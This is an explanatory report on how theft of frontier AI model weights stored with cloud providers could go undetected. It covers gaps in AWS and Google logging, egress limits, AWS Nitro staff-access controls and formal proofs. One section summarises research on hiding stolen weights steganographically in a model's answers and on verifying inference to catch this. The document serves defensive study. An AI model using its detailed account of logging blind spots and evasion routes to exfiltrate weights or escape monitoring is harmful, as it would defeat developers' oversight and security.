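# Who watches frontier AI model weights held by cloud providers, and where nobody does

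## How frontier model weights come to sit on other companies' computers

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. A developer, meaning a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI that trains and owns models, produces them by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting the weights. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

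Many copies of frontier weights sit on computers that their developer does not own. The computers belong to cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which run data centres and rent out computing power. The developer and the cloud provider therefore share the job of guarding the weights. Each logs part of what happens on the machines, and a thief could take a model unnoticed by acting only where neither company keeps logs.

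### What a copy is worth

RAND, a research organisation, grades defences for model weights on five security levels, from those that stop amateur attackers to those that stop the most capable states. RAND (2024) put the weights of frontier models in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

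Producing a frontier model's weights costs far more than storing them. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year). It also cited a cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a finished model (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes). A thief doesn't have to gather the data, do the research or train the model, but still needs some computing power and the model's architecture, the structure its engineers fixed before training. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

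Someone who runs a copy of the weights outside the cloud service also escapes the developer's checks on who uses the model and for what. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, a guide to the service in which Amazon runs Claude models for its own customers, lists Claude Mythos 5.1 under limited availability, with verification required. Amazon likewise offers GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained specially for security work, only to eligible customers (Amazon, 2026). Those restrictions belong to the service, so they would not apply to a copy running elsewhere.

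A stolen copy of a frontier model may give a commercial lead of only months. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that openly downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months, and it reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If those figures are a good guide, discovering a theft after half a year would do the developer little good, because the thief would already have gained most of the benefit.

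A theft of model weights may be discovered late because the thief only copies the file, leaving the original in place and the service running. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A developer can detect such copying only through its side effects, such as a log entry for a read, a login from an unusual location, or a rise in egress (data leaving a network or data centre).

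RAND assumed that the size of the weights would make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That is reasonable at the outer edge of a data centre if someone measures the traffic there. Size helps less inside the data centre, where a link of ten gigabits per second carries two terabytes in under half an hour and legitimate copies of the weights are constantly being moved. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that weights in training keep changing and stay within a few tightly managed clusters, whereas a model in service is a fixed file that its developer replicates across many rented machines. Each machine loads the weights into its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing, and keeps them there in readable form while the service runs.

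### Why the machines belong to someone else

Developers rent computing capacity because they need so much of it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and that it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Its filings for a stock market listing show that it also rents from other companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes a commitment of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, on terms that run into 2029. By November its data-centre commitments through 2045 totalled $895.4 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a report by Fortune. Google is the main exception, since it both trains its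 Gemini models and owns a large cloud.

Some cloud providers have other interests in the AI companies whose weights they hold. Google and Amazon are shareholders, suppliers and resellers of Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the big cloud companies also compete with it through their own models. Such a provider has a financial interest in keeping the weights safe, but it also sells a rival product. None of these reports alleges that a provider has misused its access. Anthropic did tell investors that state-backed hackers or its own insiders might reach its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The cloud providers' staff are a further group, whom Anthropic does not employ.

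### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under a "shared responsibility model." AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS operates and protects everything from the buildings and hardware up through the host (the physical server and AWS's own software on it) and the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines. The customer manages and patches the operating system in its virtual machines, looks after the applications, and configures the firewall that AWS supplies.

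The split of security duties between the cloud provider and the customer depends on the service. For a plain rented server, the customer does all of the security configuration. For a storage service such as Amazon S3, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer manages the data, chooses the encryption and sets permissions for who can read which data. Each company patches its own layer and trains its own employees.

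A developer can check its own security controls more easily than the cloud provider's. AWS says customers can use its control and compliance documentation to do their own verification, so a developer's knowledge of the host rests largely on AWS's own documents. Jain and colleagues write that the developer keeps control of the software but gives up physical control of the hardware, and cannot audit the infrastructure operators who have it. AWS's shared responsibility model also divides operating duties. Its examples of controls include physical protection, patching, configuration and staff training, but not logging.

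### Three hosting arrangements

How much of the stack the developer runs depends on the arrangement, and there are broadly three.

| Arrangement | Who administers the machine | Who administers the storage | Who controls the encryption keys for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that the developer rents and administers | Provider runs host and hypervisor; developer runs the virtual machine | Provider runs the service; developer sets the permissions | Developer chooses the encryption and who may use the keys |
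| Provider-run model service | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Site built for, or dedicated to, one developer | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

The companies usually name the operator of the servers in their announcements but seldom mention the encryption keys to the weights, so the last column is partly inferred from who operates everything else. The keys matter only while the weights are in storage, because a machine must decrypt the weights before using them.

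The first arrangement is easy to miss because the product carries a cloud company's name. Under Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, customers sign in and pay through Amazon, but Anthropic operates the software that runs the models, on AWS infrastructure. Anthropic has a similar offering on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says that Anthropic operates the inference (the running of the model to answer requests), and Microsoft confirms this. The models may also run outside the cloud company's infrastructure. For workspaces that customers created on the AWS platform before 18 September 2026, Anthropic says it may run inference outside AWS, and Foundry customers can choose between a version hosted on Azure and one that Anthropic hosts itself. Audit coverage also depends on who operates the service. AWS warns that its standard compliance programs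 and audit reports do not cover the Anthropic-run platform, and tells customers to do their own due diligence.

In a provider-run model service, the developer gives its weights to the provider, which runs the model. Amazon Bedrock is the clearest example. AWS keeps the models in its own deployment accounts, and Anthropic says its staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs Claude on Bedrock. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its models were coming to AWS in limited preview, and by 8 September Amazon had made GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, generally available through Bedrock.

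Anthropic and Amazon both advertise "zero operator access" for Bedrock, but they use the phrase to cover different people. Anthropic says its own personnel cannot get in. Amazon, writing about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, claims hardware-enforced security with zero operator access "at the chip", which would have to include Amazon's own staff. Both statements will reassure customers who worry about their prompts. But under Anthropic's version, the developer cannot monitor the machines that hold its weights and has to rely on AWS to do so.

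In the third arrangement, one developer gets all or most of a site. AWS built Project Rainier for Anthropic as a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips across several American data centres, according to Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS’s Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic*. Rainier is part of EC2, the AWS service for rented servers, so AWS's usual division of duties presumably applies, just without other tenants. The division is less clear at a West Virginia campus owned by Nscale, a young data-centre company, where Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to spend $45 billion on capacity. By October the two were discussing a second building of 460 megawatts. The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the price and the power supply but not who will administer the servers or hold the keys.

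Different companies can also own the building and the chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, traces a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus to a July filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf. A lease measured in megawatts suggests that the landlord supplies the building and electricity while someone else supplies the servers. UA.News describes a $63 billion deal, announced on 26 October, in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. If chips like these went into a building like that, Anthropic would lease the building from one company and the processors from another. A developer that also ran the hosts there would hold the records that a cloud provider normally keeps, and would be responsible for reading them.

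The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* warns that newer cloud companies specialising in AI may lack the mature security operations of the large providers, and that the scarcity of AI computing power may tempt their customers to put quick access ahead of security. Both are judgements about incentives, and the think tank does not present them as findings about any named company.

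A single model can be offered under more than one of these arrangements. Anthropic offers Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, its own platform on AWS, and Foundry on Azure, so copies of the same weights are spread across at least two cloud companies and two different operators. A thief needs only one copy and would do best to target the one with the poorest records.

### Six layers and four questions

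Between the street outside a data centre and the developer's own login page there are six places where someone could copy the weights.

- Building and hardware: the site, the cabling, the racks, the accelerators, and the management controllers, small separate computers through which operators control a server even when it is switched off.
- Host and hypervisor: the provider's software on the physical server, beneath every virtual machine.
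- Storage: the provider's services that hold the weights as files when no machine has them loaded, along with any backups.
- Provider staff: the people and internal tools with operator access, meaning access to systems that hold customers' data. This layer cuts across the previous three, because staff can work on any of them.
- The developer's virtual machines: the operating system and serving software that load the weights and answer requests.
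- The developer's accounts: the identities, permissions and passwords under which the developer's people and programs act in the cloud.

On a rented server, the provider is responsible for the first four and the developer for the last two, except that the developer sets the storage permissions. In a provider-run service, all six exist, but the machines and accounts that handle the weights belong to the provider.

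Detecting a copy made at one of these layers depends on whether the copying leaves a record, who can read the record, how long its holder keeps it, and whether anyone looks at it. A problem with any one of these is enough for the copy to go unnoticed.

The second question arises only on rented machines. A provider may keep careful logs of its own engineers' activity but not share them with the developer. The developer then learns of a theft only if the provider notices it and chooses to disclose it. The Atlantic Council notes that companies can decline to acknowledge a security incident to their customers when no rule requires them to.

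How long logs are kept limits what an investigator can examine. Anthropic advises customers of Claude on Bedrock to keep their activity logs for at least a rolling 30 days. Those logs cover the customers' use of the model, not the weights, but with any record kept for only 30 days, an investigator who starts on day 31 has already lost the first day. A failure on the fourth question is easier to recover from than a failure on the others. An investigator can still identify a thief from an unread log months later if its holder has kept it, but not if the theft was never recorded.

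## What the developer's own logs record

A developer that rents and administers its own servers can collect evidence about its weights from five sources. Four are logs that the cloud provider's services write and deliver to the developer, covering changes to cloud resources, reads of stored files, use of encryption keys, and network connections. The fifth is the monitoring software, or "agent", that the developer installs inside its virtual machines. The developer decides which logs to switch on, how long to keep them, and which employees may read them.

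### Changes to cloud resources

Cloud companies log changes to resources separately from reads of the data inside them. Starting a server, creating a storage bucket (a named container for files) or changing who may open the bucket produces a management event. Reading a file in the bucket produces a data event.

AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records management events by default, and customers can view the last 90 days of them. This history includes only calls that create, modify or delete something, and it shows one region (one geographic group of data centres) at a time. To keep a fuller or longer record, a customer must set up a "trail", which copies events into a storage bucket the customer owns. The customer can keep those files for as long as they want.

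Google's equivalent, the Admin Activity log, is harder to tamper with. Customers can't configure, exclude or disable it, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, so an intruder who takes over a developer's account can't switch it off either. Google keeps these logs for a fixed 400 days, according to *Mastering Log Retention in Google Cloud for Security and FinOps*, by the software company Binadox. Like AWS, Microsoft's Azure has long kept records of changes for 90 days by default and recorded file reads only for customers who turn that on.

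Some preparations for a theft, such as a new login or a widened permission, would show up in management events, but the copying itself would not.

### Reads of stored files

Reading a file in S3, Amazon's storage service, is an operation called GetObject. CloudTrail records it only if the customer turns on logging for data events, which costs extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. Data events also never appear in the 90-day history, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*. A developer that hadn't turned on this logging before a theft would therefore find no CloudTrail entry for the read, however quickly it looked.

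Google also leaves these records off by default for every service except its BigQuery database. The security company Trend Micro lists reads of files in Google's storage service among the entries that customers must enable. Once the records are on, Google keeps them for 30 days by default, according to Binadox. Customers can set the period from one day to 3,650 days, as Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* explains.

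Both companies give volume as the reason for the default, since a busy bucket can generate thousands of entries in a short time. That reason is good for a company that stores millions of small files, but weaker when a few weight files matter more than anything else in the account. A trail can select particular operations or buckets, so a developer could log every read of its weights without paying to log reads of everything else.

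The selection has to cover every form in which the weights are stored. If a server's virtual disk holds a copy of the weights, so does a snapshot (a saved image of that disk). AWS treats direct reads of a snapshot's contents as a separate type of data event, so a developer that logs only reads of its buckets would miss them. Google's audit logs omit reads of any resource that the owner has opened to the public. If someone made a weight bucket public, the Admin Activity log would show the permission change, but no audit log would show the downloads.

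Refused requests can be the first sign that someone is trying to reach the weights. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* says that CloudTrail logs requests that fail because the caller lacks permission, but not those that fail because the credentials are invalid. If a customer forces reads through a private network endpoint and the endpoint's own policy blocks a request, S3 delivers no log of it to anyone, so the customer loses that warning.

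S3 also has an older kind of record, the server access log. It includes failed logins, the size of the file and how long the request took, which AWS notes are all missing from CloudTrail's entries. Customers can use digital signatures to check CloudTrail files for tampering, but server access logs don't support this. CloudTrail delivers data events about every five minutes, whereas server access logs take up to a few hours and may not arrive at all. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* describes delivery as best-effort and the logs as "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests".

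### Uses of the encryption key

If the developer encrypts its weight files with a key held in AWS's Key Management Service, S3 has to call that service before it can return a readable file. AWS logs each call to the service by default, whether it decrypts data or changes a key, and whether it comes from the customer or from another AWS service acting on the customer's behalf. The key log can therefore provide evidence of a read that the storage log missed.

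Two options for saving money weaken the developer's log. The first is to leave encryption-key events out of a trail. This is tempting because routine encryption and decryption calls make up more than 99 percent of the volume, according to AWS's *Logging management events*. The developer can exclude all key events or none, and can't recover the missing ones later. The exclusion is itself logged, so a developer that finds its key log empty can look for the change that caused it. AWS advises caution about who gets permission to make that change.

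The other option is a bucket key, a short-lived key that S3 holds for the whole bucket and reuses, instead of calling the key service on every request for an encrypted file. This can cut the cost of those calls by up to 99 percent, but the remaining log entries identify the bucket instead of the file. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* says that later requests using the same bucket key do not call the key service, and that AWS does not check them against the key's access policy. S3 does fetch a new bucket key at least once for each requester, so a thief with a fresh identity would leave at least one entry. A thief using the identity of a server that had just loaded its weights might leave none. Bucket keys make sense for millions of small files, but a developer with a handful of very large ones would lose evidence and save very little money.

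The key log also omits refused requests from other AWS accounts. When someone in another account uses the developer's key successfully, AWS logs it in both accounts, but it logs a refused request only in the account that made it.

### Network connections and agents

Flow logs record the addresses at each end of a network connection and the number of bytes transferred, but not the contents. The customer has to create them. AWS collects the data outside the path of the traffic, so the logs don't slow or stop a transfer.

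AWS's *Flow log limitations* lists traffic that flow logs never record, including requests to Amazon's own DNS server (the service that turns names into network addresses) and to the address from which a virtual machine gets information about itself. If a developer runs its own DNS server, flow logs do record traffic to it. AWS also warns that flow logs may skip records because of a capacity constraint or an internal error on its side.

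Flow logs also arrive late. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, each record on current AWS servers covers a minute or less, and delivery usually takes another five minutes to AWS's log service or ten to a storage bucket, though this isn't guaranteed. A link of ten gigabits per second can carry about 450 gigabytes in six minutes. A flow log could help an investigator establish that a fast theft had happened, but it would hardly arrive in time for anyone to stop it.

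A monitoring agent can record which programs start on a machine, who logs in and which files a program opens. It matters most after the weights are loaded, because a program that copies them from a running server's memory makes no request to the storage or key service. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to stop the agent, so its records are safest if it sends them to another machine immediately. The agent can't observe activity below the virtual machine, in the provider's own software and hardware.

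### One authorised read, entry by entry

Suppose a developer starts a new server on AWS, which loads a two-terabyte model from S3. The developer has switched on every log, and the weights are encrypted with a key in the key service.

| Source | Entry for this read | On by default | Kept for | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management events | None for the read; one earlier, for starting the server | Yes | 90 days, or longer in a trail | About every 15 minutes |
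| Data events | One per request, naming the file | No | Customer's choice | About every 5 minutes |
| Server access log | Usually one per request, with file size and duration | No | Customer's choice | Best-effort, within hours |
| Key use | One per request, or as few as one in all with a bucket key | Yes, unless a trail excludes it | Customer's choice in a trail | About every 15 minutes |
| Flow log | Addresses and byte counts | No | Customer's choice | Best-effort, 5 to 10 minutes |
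| Agent | Whatever the developer has set it to record | No | Customer's choice | Depends on the developer |

AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts* explains that each data event represents a single request and gives the operation, the time and the request's parameters. Programs usually fetch large files in pieces. If this server asked for 100 megabytes at a time, the read would leave about 20,000 entries, in no guaranteed order. Someone has to add them up to see that one machine took the whole model.

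The entries show which identity read the file, but not whether the right program was using that identity or where the data went afterwards. If an intruder on the server used its credentials to fetch the file again, the new entries could look almost the same as the old ones. The only difference might be that the read came at an odd time, or that a machine fetched weights it already had. AWS sells a detection service, GuardDuty, which it says looks for unusual reads based on who made the request, from where, and with which operation.

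A developer can make suspicious reads easier to spot by reducing the number of legitimate ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's account of the security it introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes one way to do this. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires automatically. Any read by a person without a matching approval is therefore suspicious. Servers load weights every day without anyone's approval, so the method helps less against an intruder who acts through a server.

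Anthropic also says it gathers security events in one place, analyses them automatically and sends alerts about anomalies. It plants decoys as well. These suit this problem because no working service has a reason to open a decoy weight file, so even one read deserves attention.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Logs record copying only after it has begun, but an egress limit slows the copying so that someone has time to react. Anthropic describes "egress bandwidth controls" that restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments where it keeps its weights. In May 2025 it called these controls preliminary and more experimental than the other measures it had adopted, most of which follow established practice.

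The idea turns the size of the weights against the thief. If W is the size of the weights in bits and r is the rate in bits per second at which data can leave, copying them takes

t = W / r

Copying one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) at ten megabits (10⁷ bits) per second takes 800,000 seconds, a little over nine days.

By the same formula, a developer would need a limit of about 0.8 megabits per second to make the theft of one terabyte take four months, roughly the lead that Epoch AI estimated closed models have over open ones. The limit would have to be lower still if a thief accepted a cruder copy, since storing each weight in half a byte instead of two cuts W to a quarter and the time from nine days to a little over two. Because r is the total rate across every exit, capping each server separately may not be enough. If a developer caps each server at ten megabits per second and a thief controls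 a thousand of them, the combined rate is ten gigabits per second and the theft takes about thirteen minutes.

Anthropic gave no figure for its own limits. It expected them to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had already compromised its systems in other ways would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It said that setting the limits had also forced it to work out how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

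An egress limit affects only traffic that passes through the equipment enforcing it. A cap on the servers' internet link doesn't stop someone elsewhere with valid credentials from reading the file directly from the storage service, or stop a copy between buckets inside that service. Blocking those routes requires separate permissions, such as a rule that only the developer's own network may read the bucket. The cap also doesn't cover the provider's systems beneath the virtual machine. Where partners run the models, Anthropic requires "equivalent" controls and names nine, including audit logging but not egress limits, though the list may not be complete.

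The other difficulty is that a model service has to send data out to work. A service that sends 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day averages about 93 megabits per second. At that rate, someone could take out a one-terabyte model in a day if they could disguise it as answers.

### Weights hidden in a model's answers

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) study that disguise in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They assume that an attacker controls the server that runs a large language model (LLM) and has an outside accomplice who sends it ordinary-looking questions. The server alters its answers slightly so that the choice of words encodes pieces of the weights. Hiding a message in innocent material is called steganography. Simple filters can catch answers full of numbers or improbable text, but a careful attacker can hide the data in normal sentences.

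The defence relies on a model's answers being almost reproducible. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software uses a random number to choose one. That number comes from a "seed" that the operator can record. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4, and the software picks "the" whenever the random number is below 0.6. If the recorded seed yields 0.3, the software must pick "the". If the server outputs "a" instead, it has either malfunctioned or been tampered with.

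Honest servers sometimes produce different tokens from the same seed, because accelerators add numbers in different orders and round them differently. If the seed had yielded 0.5999, a tiny rounding difference could change the chosen token to "a". Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an honest run with that seed would be to produce each token, and flag tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using ordinary traffic, to limit false alarms to a chosen rate.

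The server that passes messages to and from customers logs every question and answer, with the seed and the versions of the model and code. A separate, isolated server holds a trusted copy of the model and repeats a random sample of the logged runs. The security team then examines any large discrepancies. Checking takes less compute than the original work because the second server already has the answer and can process all of its tokens in one pass, typically at three to ten times the speed of generating them.

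Random sampling is enough to catch a theft that needs many answers. If the checker examined one answer in a hundred and recognised every altered one it examined, a thief who altered a thousand answers would have less than one chance in 20,000 of escaping detection. The sampling has to be secret, because an attacker who knew which answers the checker would repeat could hide data in the rest.

The alternative for the thief is to alter answers so slightly that they pass, and here Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit. Take an answer of ℓ tokens and a threshold that tolerates τ bits of "surprise" per token, where a less likely token is a more surprising one. The thief's chance of getting a chosen message of n bits through in that answer exceeds blind guessing by at most

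(2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ

This is close to zero once n is much larger than ℓτ, so an answer can carry at most about ℓτ hidden bits. Without a check, each token could carry up to log₂ of the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000.

They tested the method on four openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to carry stolen information, which slows the theft by a factor of at least 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one, longer than the four-month lead mentioned above. (They write the daily traffic as "1000Gb", but the one-day figure works only if that means gigabytes.)

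The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (one in a hundred) while its list of contributions gives it as 10⁻² percent (one in ten thousand). If a service answers millions of questions, its security team might be able to keep up with the alerts at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

The proof also depends on assumptions that are hard to guarantee on rented machines. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the message server is the only route between the inference server and the outside world, that nobody has unrestricted physical access to the hardware, and that the log of questions and answers is complete and shows any tampering. On a rented server, the provider's host software and staff could supply other routes. The checking server also holds a trusted copy of the model, which gives the developer one more copy to guard. One of the paper's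 contributors works at Anthropic, but the paper doesn't report that any company uses the system.

### When the provider loses the records

A developer's logs can be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. In September 2024 a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software prevented some of it from uploading log data. From 2 to 19 September, customers got incomplete logs from several services, including Entra, which handles logins, and Sentinel, which companies use to detect attacks on their own systems. Microsoft told customers that the fault was not connected to any security breach. A customer investigating a suspicious login from those weeks might still find no record of it, and could not tell from the log alone whether nothing had happened or the data had been lost.

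Microsoft repaired the bug, but customers of every large cloud depend on the provider to write and deliver these logs. AWS still acknowledges in its documentation that server access logs and flow logs can have gaps. It says that usage reports may include requests missing from the server access logs, and that when it skips flow records, its cost reports count more records than it delivered. Comparing the bill with the logs is therefore a partial check, which can show a developer that something is missing but not who read the file. Both sets of figures come from AWS, so for an independent record the developer has its agents and any logs that its own software writes.

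## Cloud staff access and the records of it

A cloud provider's employees have to patch host software, replace failing parts and find out why a customer's server has slowed down. On an ordinary server, an engineer does this by logging in as an administrator, which usually gives access to everything on the machine, including a model loaded in memory. The developer's logs and agents don't reach below the virtual machine, so they wouldn't record this access.

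AWS says it has removed staff logins. Google and Microsoft let their staff access customers' data under certain conditions, and offer customers a record of the access or a chance to refuse it.

### Servers without a login

Since early 2018 AWS has based its new rented servers on a design called Nitro, which moves storage, networking and management onto separate cards with their own processors and leaves only a small hypervisor on the main processor. One component, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and AWS's control systems, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The hypervisor has no networking software and only responds to instructions. If it tried to start communication itself, AWS would treat this as a sign of a flaw or a break-in and alert its staff, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*.

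AWS says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, or read customer data on the machine's encrypted disks. Staff of every rank maintain the hosts through a fixed set of commands, none of which can return customer data. According to Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of a review by the security company NCC Group, the design also prevents engineers from running their own commands, installing special software on one customer's server, moving customer data to another machine, or bypassing the protections through an emergency procedure.

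To use a permitted command, an engineer receives a short-lived token that works only for particular resources. A quota limits how many resources the engineer can affect in a given period. Redford and Kuan liken the harm from a malicious engineer to that from a small hardware failure. On that view, the engineer might interrupt a developer's service but couldn't take its model.

AWS logs every request to use these commands, including refused ones. The log goes to a dedicated stream that the Nitro development team created and manages, and AWS monitors it constantly for suspicious requests. Redford and Kuan report that this monitoring works well in AWS's internal "red team" exercises, in which employees play the attacker. They don't mention a copy of the log for customers or say how long AWS keeps it. A developer that wanted to know which commands AWS ran on its hosts last month would have to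 ask AWS.

The design also makes subtle faults harder to repair, because AWS's engineers can't examine them on the machines where they happened. AWS says that in these rare cases it works with customers, at their request, to reproduce the fault on separate hardware that no customer uses for production.

AWS wrote in 2024 that the claim applied to the servers that matter most for AI, including those with Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia chips and the P4, P5, G5 and G6 families of GPU servers. AWS also says that its operators have no way to access data that customers send to an accelerator, which would include weights loaded into the chip's memory. AWS has written the restrictions into its Service Terms, so a customer that learned of a breach could seek a remedy under the contract, but the contract doesn't help the customer detect a breach.

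The claim covers servers and their disks, except for unencrypted network disks, which customers can still choose. It doesn't mention the S3 storage service, so weights that move from S3 to a Nitro server start out under different controls. If the developer has encrypted the file with its own key, a decryption by S3 should leave an entry in the key log, though bucket keys create gaps in that log.

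### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS hired NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 for a review that continued into the first quarter of 2023. NCC published the review in May 2023 on a page titled *AWS Nitro System API & Security Claims*. The discussion and analysis took several weeks, with planning and checking spread over several months. The consultants interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, viewed information on shared screens, and read internal documents on an AWS system without taking copies.

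NCC concentrated on the administrative commands, examining who may use them, how AWS writes and deploys them, and whether the design contains any other way in. It did no hands-on testing and did not examine in depth how AWS had built any component. The scope excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their software, physical security, and EC2's control systems in general.

Within that scope, Redford and Kuan concluded that the architecture fully supported all seven of AWS's claims, including that there is no login, that the commands can't reach customer content, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. But they wrote that they couldn't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS had told them, or confirm that the running system matched its design. They also gave no guarantee about later changes, whether AWS chose them or had them imposed on it, so their conclusion wouldn't cover a way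 in that a government ordered AWS to build.

AWS cites the review to support its claims. In its 2024 account, AWS correctly says that NCC validated the *design* of Nitro. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides by an Amazon vice president, describes an architecture review that "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". The slides don't mention that NCC did no practical testing, so a reader unfamiliar with architecture reviews might assume that NCC had tried to break into a server.

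NCC's reasoning also rests partly on incentives. Redford and Kuan argue that AWS employees have no reason to want access to customers' data and that such access would run against the company's interests. This is probably true of nearly everyone who works there, but it is less reassuring about an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited to steal a model. The developer's protection against that person depends on the commands, reviews and signatures working as AWS described them.

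### What the mathematical proofs cover

NCC excluded the hypervisor, but AWS has since produced evidence about one part of it, the Nitro Isolation Engine. This small program controls which parts of a server's memory each virtual machine can use, and the rest of the hypervisor, which runs above it, has to go through it. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced that his team at AWS had mathematically proved properties of the program. By 2026 the models and proofs had grown from about 260,000 lines to about 330,000, according to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who checked them with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

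A test checks a program on chosen inputs, while a proof establishes that a property holds for every input and state in a mathematical model of the program. AWS proved that the covered parts of the engine behave as their specification requires and never crash with a runtime error. It also proved integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine leave another's private data unchanged.

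Confidentiality takes more explaining. Imagine two servers that are identical except for the private memory of one virtual machine, where one server holds a model's weights and the other holds random numbers. If an observer outside that virtual machine can't tell the servers apart now, the observer must still be unable to tell them apart after any covered operation. In simplified form,

s₁ ≈ s₂ implies step(s₁) ≈ step(s₂)

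where s₁ and s₂ are the states of the two servers, "step" is an operation, and ≈ means "looks the same to the observer". The proof allows exceptions for information that the virtual machine is permitted to reveal. If the property holds, the covered operations give the hypervisor no way to learn the weights, even if someone has tampered with the hypervisor's own code.

Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs currently cover the operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. The proofs assume that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) are correct, so they don't cover flaws in the processor. Chong and colleagues list work still to come, including the management of devices attached through PCI, a standard connection for add-on hardware. Graphics processors usually connect to a server this way, so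 this is an important gap for model weights.

The engine also runs only on servers with Graviton5, an Amazon processor that AWS announced in December 2025. The GPU servers that AWS named in 2024 predate it. A developer serving a model on P5 machines can therefore rely on NCC's review of the design and AWS's promise, but not on the proofs.

The proofs also don't replace NCC's review, because they don't cover who may issue administrative commands or approve a software update. An update could replace the isolation engine itself, and the defence against that is AWS's process for reviewing, signing and deploying code. NCC judged that process sound based on interviews and documents. AWS plans to make the engine's source code and proofs available to third parties, which would let them check the mathematics, but someone would still have to show that the code running in the data centre is the code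 AWS proved correct.

### Google's logs and approvals

Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log entry when Google staff access their content. When Google made it generally available in 2018, it covered six services and recorded when and why an administrator had accessed data, according to eWeek's *Google’s Cloud Access Transparency Logs Now Generally Available* (2018). Google keeps these entries for 400 days, the same as Admin Activity log entries.

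The coverage is now much wider. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists rented servers, Cloud Storage, server disks, the key service and Cloud TPU, which rents out Google's own AI chips, all without stated limitations. Anthropic uses TPUs alongside Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. elsiejang1 reported in the newsletter *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing, hardware isolation meant to hide data in use from the machine's owner. Without it, the developer relies more on Google's controls over its staff and on the log.

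A second product, Access Approval, lets customers require Google to get their approval before staff access their content. Google Cloud's *Supported services* for this product also lists Cloud TPU, rented servers and Cloud Storage. A third, Key Access Justifications, attaches a reason to requests to use the customer's encryption key, so that the customer can refuse some of them. It protects weights only while they are in storage. Google Cloud's *Cloud provider access management documentation* presents the three products as increasing levels of transparency and control.

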